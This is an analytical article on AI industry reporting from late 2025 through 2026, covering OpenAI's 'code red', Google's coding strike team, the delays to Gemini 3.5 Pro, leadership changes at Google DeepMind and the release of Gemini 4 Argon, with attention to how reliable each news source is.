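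Within days of the release, The Information also reported on how OpenAI saw Google's recovery, in an exclusive by Stephanie Palazzolo and Woo, *Altman Memo Forecasts 'Rough Vibes' Due to Resurgent Google*. According to The Decoder's account of the memo, Altman had warned OpenAI's staff that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". As chief executive, Altman had little reason to flatter a competitor in front of his own employees, though he may have wanted to frighten them into working harder.

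Altman may have been worried about Gemini 3 before Google released it, although many readers took his memo as a reaction to the release. A column on The Information dated his warning to "last month", which points to October. Fortune wrote on December 2 that he had sent the memo the week before, but the exclusive was already more than a week old by then.

On Monday, December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in another memo. He wanted employees to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and easier to personalize. The Information and The Wall Street Journal both reported the memo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), but it isn't clear which reported the code red first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the code red through its own sources and credited The Information with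 first reporting that Altman would delay work on advertising and AI agents.

Fortune compared the episode with Google's own code red of December 2022, when the roles were reversed. But code reds were more routine at OpenAI than the headlines implied. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on the record that the company had declared them before to get everyone working on one thing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Google's lead was also short, and it was soon trying to catch up again after new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters reported in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026).

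## Coding, delays and new leadership, 2026

The Information's *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models*, an exclusive from April 2026, described a new group of Google DeepMind researchers and engineers assigned to catch up with Anthropic, whose tool Claude Code can plan, write, run and correct software over many steps. In the months that followed, Google missed several dates for its next flagship model, lost some of its best-known researchers and put a new person in charge of Google DeepMind. Bloomberg, Axios, Reuters, Semafor and Fortune did much of the reporting on those events.

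### The strike team

Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer, led the team. He had previously run pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, three people told The Information that Borgeaud was in charge, but only one said that Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) cited three sources for the team and then listed Brin and Kavukcuoglu as contributors, so readers could easily assume that all three sources had mentioned them.

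The evidence for Brin's role goes beyond that one source. The Information quoted a memo he had written about the effort, and Reuters later reported, citing its own source, that he urged hundreds of employees to move faster at an April town hall.

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. This is an opinion, but the researchers could compare the tools and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. Pichai more or less agreed in July, when he named coding as an area where Google needed to improve (9to5Google, 2026).

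The Information also compared how much code AI was writing at the two companies. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, put Google's share at about 50% in February. Both spoke on the record, but their figures may not measure the same thing, since a company can count a line as AI-written even if an engineer later corrected it. Cherny was also talking about a product he sells.

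Google's engineers also work in a huge private codebase, and training on public code teaches a model little about it. Google therefore planned to train some models on its own code and use them only internally. Releasing such a model might expose Google's trade secrets, because language models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* gave trade secrets as the reason for keeping the models internal. They could still help Google improve its public models, presumably by speeding up the engineers who build them.

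### Brin's memo

Brin wrote in the memo that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers". The Decoder relayed that he also required every Gemini engineer to use the company's internal AI agents for complex tasks. Google tracked employees' use of its internal coding tool, Jetski, and heise mentioned a leaderboard. A Google spokesperson told The Information that it was seeing "tremendous adoption" of its tools, which didn't contradict the report, though high adoption is less impressive when managers require it.

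Brin told employees that better coding was a step toward AI that can improve itself. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and acting on the results. A model that did this well could help build a better model, which could help build the next one. AI lab employees sometimes call the point where this process speeds up by itself a "takeoff", a word heise also used for Brin's long-term goal.

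Sherwood News went further than the other summaries and described self-improving AI as the strike team's own goal. The others suggest that the team was working on long coding tasks, in which a model has to read many files and understand what a user wants, and that Brin hoped this work would eventually lead to self-improvement. He seems to have been serious about this, because a source told Reuters in August that he had used his influence to steer resources toward self-improving AI.

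By early July, Google was already reorganizing the team. Woo reported in another exclusive, *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*, that the team would change how Google trained its models to make them better at coding and other office work, such as creating presentations. Google was also formalizing the team, which had begun as a short-term group. Woo attributed this to "people familiar with the changes", a vaguer description of sources than the one in April.

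Google might have expanded the team because it was doing well, or because the problem had proved too big for a temporary group. Woo's headline, which mentioned a "struggle to catch up" with Anthropic, suggested the second explanation. The wider remit also made commercial sense, since Anthropic and OpenAI were adapting their coding tools for other business work.

### The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Pichai said that the next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would come out in June, but it did not. In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that coding was part of the reason for the delay, according to *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026).

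Bloomberg's sources described a company with too many coding projects. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams each had their own, and the projects competed for computing power. According to Business Report's summary, *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*, Google had tried to improve Gemini's coding by updating its training data, but the results were disappointing. The strike team therefore looks more like an addition to Google's several existing responses to Anthropic than its one big response.

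Three engineers at Google DeepMind told Fortune that the company had failed to make coding a priority. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). If that engineer is right, Google was already falling behind in coding several months before Gemini 3 made it look like the leader. Two of Reuters' sources blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which had left coding with too few resources.

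Axios reported on July 23 that low morale was also partly to blame, citing six current and former employees. One of them, who had worked on training models, said Google had neglected agentic coding while it defended search and responded to ChatGPT. The engineer told Fortune almost exactly the same thing. The two may be the same person, so the reports may not independently confirm each other.

Google denied that morale was holding back its models. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered AI jobs had accepted, according to a Chinese account of the Axios story, 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026). Morale is the least convincing of the proposed causes, because a late model can also lower morale.

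The attrition rate also doesn't show who left. Fortune and Axios reported that in one week in June, Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper went to Anthropic. Google had brought Shazeer back, at great expense, less than two years earlier. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

Employees told Fortune that rivals were offering a lot of money, some researchers were tired of being behind, and others wanted shares in AI companies before they went public. There was also a political dispute over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the deal in June, and Axios heard that departing employees often brought it up in exit interviews. Google denied that large numbers of people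 had left because of it.

Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out. Fortune reported on August 10 that it had missed three deadlines and quoted a Google spokesperson saying it was in testing. The next day, IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Google might have shelved the model and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis also said Gemini had fallen to eighth place among AI labs on one widely used index.

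SemiAnalysis was right about the model. Bloomberg reported at the end of September that Google had abandoned it. The spokesperson's statement may still have been true in August, since a company can test a model and then decide against releasing it.

### Hassabis steps aside

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would also keep running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind's daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, but did not get Hassabis's old title of chief executive.

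Jeff Dean left the same day, after 27 years at Google. He was starting a company called Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Google would invest in the company and provide its cloud computing. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical leaders. Shazeer, another of the people most closely associated with the model, had already left for OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

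In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers reassured The Information's readers that the news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had really been running the lab day to day and Hassabis would remain its public face and visionary. Peers gave no source for this but pointed to Woo's well-sourced profile of Kavukcuoglu from the previous year. He was more tentative about Dean, passing on "chatter" Woo had heard inside Google that Dean was less central to Gemini than before.

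Semafor gave a similar but more personal account. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said he had been moving away from the job for at least a year. They said nobody had pushed him out and he had struggled to enjoy being a technology executive. They may well be right, but such sources are often close to the executive they describe, and friends of Hassabis would prefer to describe his departure as a choice.

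Reuters interviewed seven people and published its account a week later. Five said Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year before. Two said Hassabis had started handing management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. That is surprising because Victor's 2024 profile in The Information described control as what Hassabis most wanted. He may have wanted authority over how Google released its AI without wanting to manage the people who built it, or Victor's source may have read too much into a complaint at a staff meeting.

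Fortune's sources were much less relaxed than Peers. Three Google DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) took a similar view of where power had gone.

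Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Fortune that Hassabis and much of the unit's leadership would stay in London, and that Google DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and its autonomy in research. But a Google spokesperson also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, would have the final say on major decisions. Those decisions could therefore be made outside London even if much of the leadership stays there.

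### How far the accounts conflict

Peers, Semafor and Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu had been running Gemini well before August. An engineer told Fortune that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Woo's 2025 profile had described this shift while it was happening.

The disagreement is mostly about whether this made the announcement unimportant. An investor wondering if Gemini would suffer could take reassurance from the same man staying in charge. But Google DeepMind also does a lot of research that has little to do with Gemini. Three people told Reuters that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to pursue such work, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those staff. Dean could have been marginal to Gemini, as Woo had heard, and still important to these researchers.

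Peers also wrote before the August 6 staff meeting. Two people told Reuters that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at the meeting that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. That is a real but limited loss of independence, and it makes "doesn't mean much" look a little too dismissive.

It is harder to say whether Hassabis would have left the job if Gemini had been doing better. One of the engineers in Fortune's report thought Google's problems might have sped up the change, while Semafor's sources emphasized his own wishes. The most useful evidence would be the date he or Pichai first proposed the change. If Hassabis asked to step aside before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June date, Semafor's version becomes much more likely.

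The argument about London would be easier to settle, because it depends on who now controls hiring, budgets and AI chips for the research teams there, and on whether those teams keep working on projects that don't help Gemini. A new version of The Information's organization chart could show some of this, especially if it listed who reported to Hassabis before August and who does now. The allocation of chips may be the best test. A source told Reuters that Google Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease their disputes with Google DeepMind over chip supply. If Cloud gets more chips and the London researchers get fewer, the engineers in Fortune's report will have been right to worry.

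### Gemini 4

Pichai had already begun to talk about Gemini 4 in July. He said Google was aiming for "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out", and that its first priority in allocating chips was having enough to compete there. An August forecast from FutureSearch gave mid-June 2027 as the median date for Gemini 4's general release, with a 10% chance of a release before mid-March.

On September 23, Kavukcuoglu said at The Information's AI Agenda Live Summit that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, as the site reported in *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Golberg (2026) added in *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* that the model was in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine its behavior, and that Kavukcuoglu expected to release it well before the end of the year.

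In 2023, Victor had needed unnamed sources to find out when Gemini was coming, and some of the dates changed after he published them. This time, the head of Google DeepMind gave the news himself, on the site's own stage. Readers knew who was speaking, but he also had a lot to gain from making the model sound good.

Google announced the model, Gemini 4 Argon, a week later. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for "real-world coding", office work and cyber defense. At first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google said the model was state of the art on certain coding and office-work benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several.

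The same day, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had used Gemini 4 were disappointed. They said it did well on benchmarks but struggled with some real coding tasks, and one said it was weak at designing website and app interfaces. Two people thought Google had tuned the model too closely to benchmarks. But Bloomberg also quoted an employee who said there was broad consensus inside Google that Gemini 4 was at the frontier. These details come from 鲍's Chinese summary, *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, which also reported that Google had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro because it missed internal targets.

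Google told Bloomberg that the claims about poor coding were inaccurate, a dispute covered in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026). As evidence, Google referred Bloomberg to Kavukcuoglu's remarks at The Information's summit, where he had expressed complete confidence in his team and insisted that Google was at the frontier. He had spoken a week before Bloomberg published its story, so he wasn't responding to any of the specific complaints. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini's products, told Axios that many Google employees were relying on the model for their hardest coding and research problems.

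Doshi and Bloomberg's sources could both be right, since a model can help many engineers and still disappoint others, particularly those who design websites. Outsiders could judge for themselves from October 13, when Kavukcuoglu announced that Google was opening Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. That was five months before the earliest date FutureSearch had considered at all likely.
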